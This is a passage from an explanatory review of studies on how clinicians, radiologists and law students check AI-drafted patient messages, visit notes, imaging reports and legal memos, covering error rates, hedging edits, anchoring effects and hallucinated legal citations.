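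No group answered the same messages without drafts, so the experiment measured how well doctors check drafts, not how much harm the drafts caused. A doctor without a draft might also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, particularly from a parent's short message, or give last year's vaccine advice. The oncologists' experiment included unaided replies but had no agreed list of errors. A future experiment could combine the two designs by planting errors in drafts and randomly assigning doctors to answer with or without the faulty drafts.

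This result is compatible with the cataract result because the drafts differed in quality. The surgeons' drafts were mostly good, so their answers were too, even with few changes. The primary care doctors sent bad advice because they made few useful changes to four bad drafts.

### How far a draft is from a doctor's reply

Whether a doctor adopts the draft's advice matters only if she would have given different advice herself. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the Dartmouth study of 146,000 portal conversations, measured the difference between a draft's advice and the clinician's own. Each conversation paired a patient's message with the reply a clinician had sent, and the researchers used about 144,000 of these pairs to train models. Nobody in the study edited an AI draft. Dartmouth's press release describes a portal that uses AI to draft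 replies, but the hospital had not adopted such drafts for live messages.

They then tested AI drafts on 700 other messages. For 300, they had the replies clinicians had sent in ordinary work. For the other 400, they asked clinicians to write an ideal reply, with no time limit and a form that prompted them for each kind of content. A separate AI model compared each draft with the clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, to identify content the clinician would not have to rewrite.

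The comparison gives two numbers. *Precision*, *P*, is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and *recall*, *R*, is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The score combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a draft has ten sentences and the clinician's reply has four, two of which match sentences in the draft, precision is 0.2, recall is 0.5 and the score is about 0.29. The best models in the study scored 0.25 to 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 25 to 26% reduction in editing.

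The best AI drafts overlapped with a given clinician's reply about as much as a colleague's reply did. For 40 messages, the researchers collected replies from three clinicians and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, which gave an average score of 0.24. This fits the low agreement between the oncologists when they wrote by hand, and it makes "what the doctor would have written" a rather unreliable standard. Clinicians differed particularly over contingency plans. Some thought that telling patients what to do if things got worse burdened them too much.

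The score predicts editing effort only if clinicians keep editing until the draft contains what they would have written alone. The Boston oncologists did not do this; if they had, their edited replies would have been closer to 34 words than to 160. The score may therefore predict how much a draft could change a doctor's message better than it predicts how long the doctor will spend editing it.

Models without special training or instructions also included a medical assessment, such as a possible diagnosis or an explanation of a test result, in 89% of their drafts, while clinicians included one in 34% of their replies. The models asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts and the clinicians did in 36% of replies, although the form that prompted clinicians for questions may have raised their figure. In one example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant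 nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

When models were trained to write the kinds of content that clinicians want, 29% of their drafts included questions about symptoms, so later systems won't necessarily have this fault.

### Drafts in daily use

Doctors in an experiment have to do something with the draft, but at work they can ignore it, and usually do. At Stanford, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts they were offered, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. They reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion but spent no less time on messages. In another pilot in the review, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, and only 2.6% of the drafts went out with little or no editing.

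*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of their drafts. The rate rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its instructions to the model. Replies that used drafts went out nearly 7% faster. But the software also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which made up 80% of the total. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, the researchers estimate that reading a draft as well as the patient's message adds 135% to reading time, which clinicians spend even if they reject the draft.

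Doctors who start from an AI draft may not keep much of it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 messages sent by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. The clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of all the messages. In that quarter, the median word overlap between the draft and the sent reply was 86%, compared with 16% when clinicians started from a blank page. These replies were also longer than those started from a blank page (54 words against 34) but took about the same time, because clinicians wrote them faster after spending longer reading.

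*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), the best-controlled live study, found much the same. It randomly assigned 52 physicians in San Diego to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who had none. Across 10,679 replies, the drafts increased reading time by about 22% and made replies about 18% longer, but did not significantly change the time physicians spent replying.

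The San Diego researchers also published three drafts beside the messages that physicians sent. One patient had a sore elbow, and the draft raised the possibility of an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the friendly opening but wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that an examination should come first. In another reply, the physician kept the good wishes for a trip to Thailand but replaced much of the medical content, including the advice about a drug's dose. Three examples from thousands of messages can't show how often physicians keep a draft's friendly wording but change its medical advice.

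Doctors at work appear far more independent of AI drafts than the doctors in the experiments. They reject most drafts, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the ones they used. The difference may be partly real, since doctors at work know that an actual patient will read the message. But they also choose which drafts to use, so a close match between a draft and the final reply may only mean that the doctor picked a draft she already agreed with.

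A draft may influence a doctor's reply even if the doctor rejects it. The software displays the draft before the doctor chooses whether to start from it or from a blank reply, and the essay writers in Williams-Ceci's experiment shifted their opinions even when they accepted none of the suggested words. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the advice in replies started from blank before and after a clinic introduces drafts. Studies of these deployments measured use, length and time instead.

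### Errors that reach patients

A second Stanford study, by a different group from the Boston one, comes closest to counting errors in live use. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected three months of patients' messages, AI drafts and the replies that clinicians sent. They had an AI judge check 1,570 of the drafts for errors, using similar past messages and their answers for comparison. It found at least one error in 307 drafts, or about 20%, ranging from poor clinical reasoning to a lack of empathy.

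Clinicians had used 132 of the 1,570 drafts. The judge found 0.27 errors per draft in these and 0.69 in the ones they discarded. This is the best evidence from real work that clinicians give bad drafts less weight than good ones. They may have noticed the errors, or they may have used drafts for easy messages, where the model makes fewer mistakes.

By contrast, missed escalation, where the draft fails to treat a problem as urgent enough, was slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. Those 132 drafts contained only about 36 errors of all kinds (0.27 per draft), so this difference may well be due to chance. It is still worth following up because missed escalation is the fault in Mr Ellis's draft and in two of the four drafts that Biro and colleagues planted.

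The judge is also unreliable. In 100 drafts that a physician checked independently, the physician found errors in 57 and the judge flagged errors in 36. More importantly, the judge checked the drafts and not the messages that patients received. Clinicians may have removed all of the errors before sending their replies, or none of them. The Stanford archive also holds the replies that clinicians sent, so researchers could find out by checking those 132 messages by hand.

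## Do clinicians correct AI-written visit notes and imaging reports?

Suppose Mr Ellis's doctor calls him in that afternoon. She examines his calf, tells him it could be a clot and sends him for a scan. An *ambient AI scribe*, software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, prepares a note for her to correct and sign. This draft should be easier to review than the reply to his message, because she was in the room. It is also less likely to mislead her, because she has already decided what she thinks is wrong with the leg.

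AI scribes have spread quickly. *Beyond human ears* reports that more than 7,000 physicians in one large health system used them in 2.5 million visits over 14 months. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomized trial with 238 physicians, found that one product cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% relative to a control group, while another made no significant difference. Physicians who used either product reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

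### Errors in the drafts

Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. They rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit, and judged 94.7% of these free of significant errors, meaning errors that could do serious harm if left uncorrected. Of the other 19 drafts, one included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

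Physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented information in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the software included something from the conversation but got it wrong or attributed it to the wrong person. Inventions were less common than omissions but more likely to be dangerous. Physicians rated the invention as potentially serious in 9 of the 41 drafts that had one, and the omission in 7 of 64. *For the record* reports the same pattern elsewhere: 44% of invented sentences could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of omissions.

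The true number of omissions may be higher, because the physicians judged the drafts from memory. A doctor who had forgotten that a patient mentioned losing weight would not notice that the draft left it out.

The 94.7% describes the drafts before anyone edited them, so the safety of the final notes depends on what the physicians changed. The scribe's vendor supplied a form of edit distance for 960 notes. The median note had 9% of its words changed, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, while another changed an average of 69.3%.

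Physicians left 14.9% of the drafts unedited, but they could reasonably have left many more alone, since they had no complaint about 68% of the drafts they rated. If 5.3% of all 7,545 drafts contained a serious error, there were about 400 such drafts in two months. Taylor did not match the ratings to the edits, so physicians may have corrected all 400 or missed many of them. The physicians had also volunteered to try the scribe early, and most rated fewer drafts than the project asked for.

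Doctors have something to add to these drafts. In a comparison by the Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits. Raters who did not know who had written each note scored the human ones higher for all five visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The clinicians may have taken more care than they would at the end of a long day. The scribes also differ from one another. *For the record* cites a finding that only 35.8% of statements were consistent across different scribes' notes on the same visit. A doctor who edits lightly will therefore sign a rather different note depending on which product her hospital bought.

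### What doctors change, and why

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the signed versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They classified 713 edits, some under more than one heading. Tests, procedures and other orders featured in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30%, medicines in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Changes of terminology (12%) and style (7%) were much less common. In one draft, a patient was taking "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra twice a day, and the clinician changed the dose to 500 mg. Other edits corrected which side of the body was affected, or changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit.

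Clinicians evidently edit the content of AI drafts as well as the wording. But the researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, and they did not check whether the drafts or the corrections were right. Their percentages therefore cover only the errors and gaps that clinicians noticed, and the mix of those that clinicians missed could be different.

In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the same group then asked 30 clinicians at the hospital why they edit. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. One AI scribe had recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's own. Another had picked up a conversation about someone else's chemotherapy when a nurse came in to ask about it. More clinicians, 25, mentioned billing, legal protection or matching the note to the evidence. A neurosurgeon said that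 an insurer may refuse to approve an operation unless the note states how many weeks of physical therapy the patient has tried. A surgeon might therefore edit a note heavily for the insurer and still overlook a wrong dose.

Some clinicians have also changed how they talk. When a patient points at a rash, they say aloud that it is on the right arm so that the scribe will record it. Others narrate the physical examination or recite the plan at the end of the visit. This probably improves the drafts, and patients may like hearing the plan again. Guo and colleagues worry that doctors will use more medical jargon to suit the software and patients will understand less.

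### From "likely" to "possibly"

Several of the interviewed clinicians complained that AI scribes overstate certainty in their drafts. One said "possibly" during visits, but the draft stated the diagnosis as definite. In Mr Ellis's case, the doctor might say "this could be a clot" and receive a note that lists deep vein thrombosis as his diagnosis. If she signs it, the next doctor may treat him as someone who has had a clot, even if the scan found nothing.

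*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether doctors correct how certain an AI draft sounds. The researchers compared the draft and final versions of 62,811 note sections from two AI scribes. They searched the passages that clinicians had reworded for 536 terms associated with hedging, such as "likely" and "maybe". Clinicians added a hedge where the draft's wording had none in 4,803 sections and removed all the hedging in 3,135, so additions were about 1.5 times as common as complete removals.

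If doctors simply took over the draft's tone, neither number would be so large. But it is hard to conclude much more than that.

The study's biggest problem is that it can't count the overconfident statements that clinicians left uncorrected. If a scribe wrote "deep vein thrombosis" in 1,000 notes where the doctor had said "possibly", and doctors corrected 100 of them, the comparison would include the 100 added hedges but not the other 900 errors. To measure how often doctors miss these errors, researchers would need recordings of the visits, so they could check whether the notes express more certainty than the doctors did.

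Clinicians also tended to lengthen the passages they reworded. These passages grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45 (up 43%), and the number of hedging terms in them rose from 6,990 to 10,381 (up 49%). That works out to about 2.9 hedging terms per hundred words before editing and 3.0 after, so nearly all of the extra hedging could come from the added length.

The list of terms makes this worse because Zhou and colleagues classed 386 of the 536 terms as making a statement less certain and only 46 as making it more certain. A longer passage has room for more words from the list, and most of those count as expressing uncertainty. The imbalance would matter little if the passages had stayed the same length, since the method would detect a deleted "maybe" as easily as an added one. The list also includes "or" and "if", which often have nothing to do with doubt.

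Direct swaps are better evidence because they don't depend on length. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times. The opposite change isn't among the ten most common swaps, so it can't have happened more than 19 times. This suggests a real preference for caution, although 71 changes are few across 62,811 sections. In Guo and colleagues' sample, too, few edits (4.1%) changed how certain the note sounded.

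More cautious wording isn't always more accurate. One doctor described writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" to protect against legal action if the disease appears later. Such a hedge may reflect concern about lawsuits more than the patient's condition.

Hedging also doesn't establish whether the note describes the right problem. Guo and colleagues describe one edit that went further. The draft stated a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a disease of the muscles and skin, and the clinician changed it to a suspected drug reaction after a negative blood test. This clinician replaced the draft's account of the problem, as Mr Ellis's doctor had to do with his message. Nobody has counted how often clinicians make this kind of edit.

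### Errors that match the doctor's memory

The most encouraging figures on review come from an older technology, speech recognition software that types what a doctor dictates. *For the record* reports that human review reduced the share of these notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. That would leave about one in eight faulty notes uncorrected. The figures appear to come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, by Zhou (a different Zhou), Blackley and colleagues (2018). Professional transcriptionists also worked on those documents, so the reduction can't all be due to the doctors' own review.

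Notes drafted by ambient scribes are probably harder to review than dictated ones. A misheard word often turns a dictated sentence into nonsense, which a reader notices, but an invented sentence in an AI draft usually reads well. An ambient scribe also omits some of what was said, while dictation software is only supposed to transcribe. Review probably removes many serious errors from ambient notes too, but the figures for dictation can't be used to estimate how many.

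Even an attentive doctor can't correct a mistake that matches what she remembers. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five visits in Spanish and English with 20 scripted interpreter errors. One AI scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes, and another carried 12. In one visit, the clinician asked about black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, and about bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes wrote that the patient had denied having either. A doctor who speaks no Spanish would remember asking the full question and hearing "no", so the note would look right to her.

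The clinician would have made the same mistake if she had written the note herself, so the AI scribe did no extra harm in that visit. In another visit, an AI scribe did better than an unaided doctor could have. The interpreter failed to mention that a child wheezed at night, but the scribe picked it up from the Spanish and included it in the note.

### Longer notes and larger bills

In the United States, the note also helps to determine what a doctor can charge, and AI notes might raise that charge. *Large Language Models in Surgery* cites a study by Moura and colleagues in which financial productivity rose by 12.1% within 50 days of the introduction of a service that combined AI with human scribes. One possible explanation is that doctors used to leave out work they had done. A clinician interviewed by Guo and colleagues said that discussing a treatment the patient then declines still takes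 time, and that recording it justifies the charge. Another possible explanation is that the software makes visits look more complex than they were. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and medical coding, describes a vendor that advertised its scribe's effect on revenue, so vendors at least have a motive. In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, clinicians said that AI did not help them see more patients but did help them capture the language that payers require, which fits either explanation. To distinguish between the two, someone would have to compare the bills with recordings of the visits.

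### Reports on an image the radiologist can see

Radiologists can check a draft against the scan on the screen beside it instead of relying on memory. They are also used to starting from text they did not write, such as a trainee's report or a template that describes every organ as normal.

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, compared such a template with AI drafts. One qualified radiologist and two trainees each reported on 20 chest CT scans, using the template for half and a draft for the other half. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the scans' original reports, and in half of the cases the researchers had it insert one to three errors, such as a made-up abnormality or the omission of a real one. The drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 seconds to 435. Another radiologist checked the finished reports and found an average of 0.27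 serious errors per report that began as an AI draft and 0.38 per report that began as a template, but the difference was not significant.

It would be a mistake to read this as proof that the seeded errors did no harm. The averages correspond to about 8 serious errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29, so the error rate with drafts was about 0.70 times the rate with templates. A rough 95% confidence interval for that ratio is

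0.70 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/8 + 1/11))

or 0.28 to 1.75. The results are therefore compatible with drafts that prevent 72% of serious errors and with drafts that increase them by 75%. Even this interval is too narrow, since it treats the errors as independent although the same three people read the same 20 scans.

Any harm would also have been concentrated in the roughly 15 reports that began with a seeded error, too few for a meaningful comparison. The researchers published the total number of serious errors in the final reports but not the share of seeded errors that remained, so the miss rate is unknown. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

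Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied radiologists' ordinary work in a 12-hospital system around Northwestern University. They compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they had the drafts. Average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160, while colleagues who did not use the drafts became no faster.

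These radiologists edited the drafts a good deal. The median number of word changes was 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. The figure for Taylor's visit notes was 9%, but the vendor divided by the length of the final note instead. Colleagues rated 800 reports, half from each period, without knowing which had begun as drafts. They found no significant difference in accuracy, and no more omissions or superfluous content in the reports that began as drafts. Radiologists later corrected or added to 17 of the reports written from drafts and 16 of the earlier ones.

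This is good evidence that drafts did not make ordinary reports much worse, but weaker evidence about rare, serious errors. If drafts caused one dangerous mistake in every 200 reports, the 400 that reviewers rated would contain only two on average. Later corrections include only the errors that somebody noticed. The study was also not randomized, and because the draft was an optional template, radiologists may have used it mainly for X-rays where it looked right.

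Among 97,651 X-rays, radiologists found 33 unexpected collapsed lungs that needed an urgent call to the patient's doctors, and the same model missed 9 of them. In eight of those nine, the radiologist had described the collapse as small, suspected or uncertain. The drafts were thus most likely to be wrong where a hurried reader might also miss the collapse. But the model also spotted a large collapse that a preliminary human reading had missed. The hospital had already sent the patient home, and it didn't call the patient back until six hours later because the researchers were running the alerts silently and no clinician saw them.

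### Less time looking

A draft can save time by reducing typing or by reducing the time a reader spends on the image, and the second is more worrying. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of two medical students and six trainee radiologists as they reported on 35 chest X-rays. The readers did this three times, at least two weeks apart, first typing their own text, then filling in a form with graded findings, and finally correcting a form that an AI had filled in.

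Average time per X-ray fell from 88 seconds with free text to 37 with the blank form and 25 with the form prefilled by AI, so most of the saving came from the form itself rather than the AI. The prefilled form also improved accuracy. Agreement with a panel of six experts, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 with free text, 0.60 with the blank form and 0.71 with the prefilled form.

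The four least experienced readers fixed their eyes on the X-ray for an average of 16.5 seconds with the blank form and 8.8 with the prefilled one. For the four more experienced readers, the average hardly changed, from 6.1 seconds with the blank form to 6.5 with the prefilled one. With so few readers, no difference in gaze between the forms was statistically significant, and by the third session everyone had already seen the same X-rays twice. The pattern is still consistent with novices using the AI's answers to decide where they could stop looking. That worked well here because the AI was usually right. The experiment included no deliberately wrong suggestions, unlike the mammography experiment in which wrong AI ratings sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy.

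These readers would have done better by correcting less. The AI alone scored 0.81, so some of their changes must have replaced right answers with wrong ones. The researchers had told them the AI was a work in progress, and six of the eight said they had little trust in it. Reviewers can evidently distrust a draft too much, and doing so made these readers less accurate.

### More diagnoses of pneumonia

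A randomized trial in China comes closest to showing a draft changing a diagnosis. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned 20 junior radiologists to write reports with or without drafts from a small model based on DeepSeek's Janus-Pro. For each of 296 patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report. Those with drafts took 121 seconds per report, compared with 148 for those without. Expert raters scored the quality of the reports at 4.36 out of 5 with drafts and 4.12 without.

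Reports that the junior radiologists edited from the model's drafts were better than those by either the model or the juniors alone. A majority of five experts preferred the model's unedited reports to those of unaided juniors in only 30.4% of cases, but preferred the edited drafts in 54.3%.

But the radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of the patients, while the radiologists without drafts diagnosed it in 36.1%. Both groups saw the same patients, so differences between patients can't explain the gap of about 48 diagnoses. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts made the juniors more confident, so that they wrote, for example, "bilateral bronchitis" instead of "possible bilateral bronchitis".

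Zhou, Guo and colleagues found the reverse in visit notes, where clinicians more often added caution. The difference may depend on whether reviewers have already formed an opinion when they read the draft. A doctor who has just examined a patient has her own sense of how certain the diagnosis is and can see that the note overstates it. A radiologist with one to three years' experience, looking at a faint shadow, may have no firm opinion before reading the draft and may take one from it.

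The extra diagnoses may have been correct. The experts' higher ratings support this, but they reflect other radiologists' judgment rather than a test that could confirm pneumonia, so it is unclear how many of the 48 patients had it. A senior radiologist revised the reports before any patient received one. In the trial, the senior radiologist had two independent reports on each patient, one of them written without AI. In ordinary use, they would have only one report, which might already include the model's diagnosis.

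## What happens to legal work drafted or revised with AI?

Like the junior radiologists in China, law students facing an unfamiliar area of law may have no firm opinion of their own when they read an AI draft. For *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), four law professors at the University of Minnesota, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, gave about 100 second- and third-year students a problem about servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that bind an object's later owners. The professors registered in advance a prediction that students who began with AI would write better first memos but understand the law less well afterwards. They were wrong about the students' understanding.

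### Four tasks in three hours

Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's commentary on the trial, describes the tasks. Each student played a junior lawyer whose boss wanted a memo summarising the legal rule in five sources, and had up to 75 minutes to write it. Students then had ten minutes to answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources. Next, they had an hour to write a second memo applying the rule to a new client's situation. Finally, they had 20 minutes to revise the second memo.

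The researchers randomly chose which students used AI (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) for the first memo. All students answered the questions and wrote the second memo without AI, and all used it for the revision. The researchers told the students who began with AI to upload the sources, ask for a synthesis, check it against the sources and ask follow-up questions. The trial therefore tested AI use by people who had just been told to check its output, and they may have been more careful than busy lawyers are.

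Minnesota Law's own summary, *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, reports that AI improved the first memo by 50% to 70%. An article on the trial by the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports that the average student ranked at the 25th percentile for quality without AI and at the 71st with it. This is a large benefit, but it doesn't show how much the students added to Gemini's text, since a student who handed in that text unread might have gained too.

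A reader objected on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports that 75 minutes was too short for anyone to absorb the sources without help. Schwarcz replied in the comments on the post *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* that the sources filled only 12 pages, the memo needed only about 750 words, and students without AI used 69 minutes on average. He acknowledged that nobody knows how they divided that time between reading and writing.

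### Better understanding or better notes?

On the closed-book questions, the two groups averaged 3.86 and 3.88 correct out of six. AI evidently did not ruin the students' understanding, but six questions are a coarse test. If every student had the same 64% chance of answering each question correctly, two groups of 50 could differ by almost half a question through luck alone. The trial could easily have missed a small loss or gain in comprehension.

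In the third task, when neither group could use AI, the students who had begun with it wrote better memos than the others. This advantage disappears once the researchers control for the quality of the first memo. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz concludes from this that AI helped students understand the rules better and that they carried this understanding into the next task.

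But the students still had their first memos during the third task. A good memo could have helped them because they had learned from it or because they could consult it, and controlling for its quality can't separate the two explanations. The closed-book scores suggest the second, since students who had used AI did no better than the rest when relying on memory and had an advantage only when they could consult what they had written. Schwarcz may still be right, because applying a rule to new facts takes a different kind of understanding from answering multiple-choice questions. Taking the memos away before the third task, or giving both groups the same one, would help show which explanation is correct.

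Even if the less flattering explanation is right, this is a good result for AI drafts, because a lawyer preparing for a hearing normally has her notes with her and benefits from better ones. But the trial lasted about three hours, so it can't show how a year of working this way affects a lawyer's skill.

### Why strong memos got worse

When students revised their memos with Gemini, weak memos tended to improve, while strong ones often got worse. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports gains of nearly two points among the lowest scorers and losses of up to eight among the highest.

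Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left deferred too much to the AI. He says it can subtly make a writer's words less precise, and the writer overlooks the change because she already knows what she meant. A lawyer who wrote "the buyer may be bound if she knew of the restriction" could accept "buyers are bound by known restrictions" as a tidier version of the same sentence. Unlike the doctor with Mr Ellis's message, the student decided what to say before the AI offered any wording, so the greater danger is that she loses a distinction she had already drawn, rather than that she adopts the AI's view of the problem. Schwarcz offers his explanation as speculation, and the trial did not test it.

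Some of the pattern could have arisen even if Gemini had no effect. A memo's mark depends partly on its quality and partly on luck, such as whether the marker was generous. The memos with the highest marks are more likely to have had good luck, and those with the lowest marks bad luck. The same luck probably won't recur at a second marking, so both groups will tend to move towards the average, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*.

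Let *m* be the average mark, *x* a memo's first mark, and *r* the share of the variance in marks that reflects real differences in quality. If nobody changes the memo, its expected second mark is roughly

*m* + *r*(*x* − *m*)

Suppose the average score is 60 and *r* is 0.8. If a memo first scored 80, its expected score from a second marker is 60 + 0.8 × 20, or 76. If it first scored 40, its expected score is 44. The strong memo appears to lose four points and the weak one to gain four, even though neither has been revised.

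The effect should be smaller here than between two separate exams. A student who happened to think of the best argument during the third task still has it in her memo when she revises, so only some of the luck in her first score, such as a marker's generous mood, is lost. Marking luck should also raise the scores of weak memos about as much as it lowers those of strong ones. The gain of two and the loss of eight look unequal, but they can't be compared directly because eight is the size of the worst losses, not the average loss among strong memos. Strong memos also have less room to improve.

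Because every student used AI to revise, it is unclear how 20 minutes of tired revision would have changed the memos without it. A control group that revised without AI would have solved most of this problem. An easier, partial remedy is to have two people mark each original memo independently, then use one mark to identify the strong memos and the other as the baseline for measuring how far they fell. That way, a generous mark from the first marker would not be mistaken for a decline after revision.

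Earlier trials are mixed on whether AI holds back the best students. When Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave students GPT-4 for law exams, the weakest students did better and the strongest did worse. Schwarcz says that high performers also benefited in a later trial with better tools. The harm in Minnesota may come from this kind of late, hurried revision rather than from AI assistance in general.

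### Students are not judges

Schwarcz considers his students good proxies for lawyers in their first or second year of practice. He expects senior lawyers to get more out of AI because they have spent years judging whether other people's work is good enough. He hasn't tested this because he hasn't been able to pay 100 of them for three hours of their time. Experience could help or hurt. A specialist would know which exception a memo ought to mention and might notice its absence where a student would not, but she might also read faster, trust her own judgment, and miss it.

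The students in the trial worked on an unfamiliar problem and were given all the sources for it. Practising lawyers more often know the field, lack a complete set of sources to check against, and have a client whose aims may conflict with the tidiest argument.

Students can also differ from professionals in what sways them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a case from an earlier experiment with students and professional judges. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of the model and the students, but sympathy did not. The judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. A judge who started from such a model's draft might pay more attention to precedent or might override the draft, and the students' behaviour would be a poor guide to which she would do.

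No published experiment appears to have tested whether practising lawyers or judges anchor on AI drafts. A little work with lawyers has addressed other questions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a study by Tan and colleagues in which an AI tool for checking licences saved four software lawyers substantial time. The study did not quantify any change in their accuracy, and four lawyers would be too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

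### Invented content in finished work

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported the first randomized trial of AI in legal analysis. GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. That result changed with the two better tools compared in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026). One was OpenAI's o1-preview, a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, which uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software first finds relevant legal sources and a language model then writes an answer based on them.

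Needham's *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (2025) describes a study in which 127 students each completed six assignments, two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. Both tools improved quality in four of the six assignments. The version of the paper covered in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports gains of about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. The work improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract students had to draft. The makers of both tools gave the researchers free access but no money.

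The evidence on accuracy was mixed. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that researchers found 11 pieces of invented content in the work students did with o1-preview, 3 in the work with Vincent and 4 in the work without AI. Each condition covered about 254 assignments, so even 11 is a small number. If o1-preview made no difference, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time.

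These are the errors that remained after the students' review. Nobody reported how many errors the tools had introduced, so the share the students missed is unknown.

Tools built for lawyers invent content often enough to need checking. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh and colleagues, counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Leading retrieval-based research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of responses, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes, though the current versions may do better. Westlaw's tool made up a provision in the federal bankruptcy rules. Lexis+ AI relied on a standard from a real abortion case that the Supreme Court had since overruled. Checking that the cited source exists would catch the first error but not the second.

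What an AI tool shows the reviewer may matter as much as how often it errs. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared AI summaries of legal complaints with AI highlighting of the complaints in an experiment with 206 law students. Highlighting cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes a tool that provides highlights and citations for reviewing debt cases in which the defendant never responded. In a randomized trial, people who used it worked faster and more accurately. Both highlighting tools direct the reader back to the original document, which may be why they helped, but neither experiment shows that a drafted memo would have done worse on the same task.

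### Two thousand cases and no failure rate

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of legal decisions about this kind of AI fabrication. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026).

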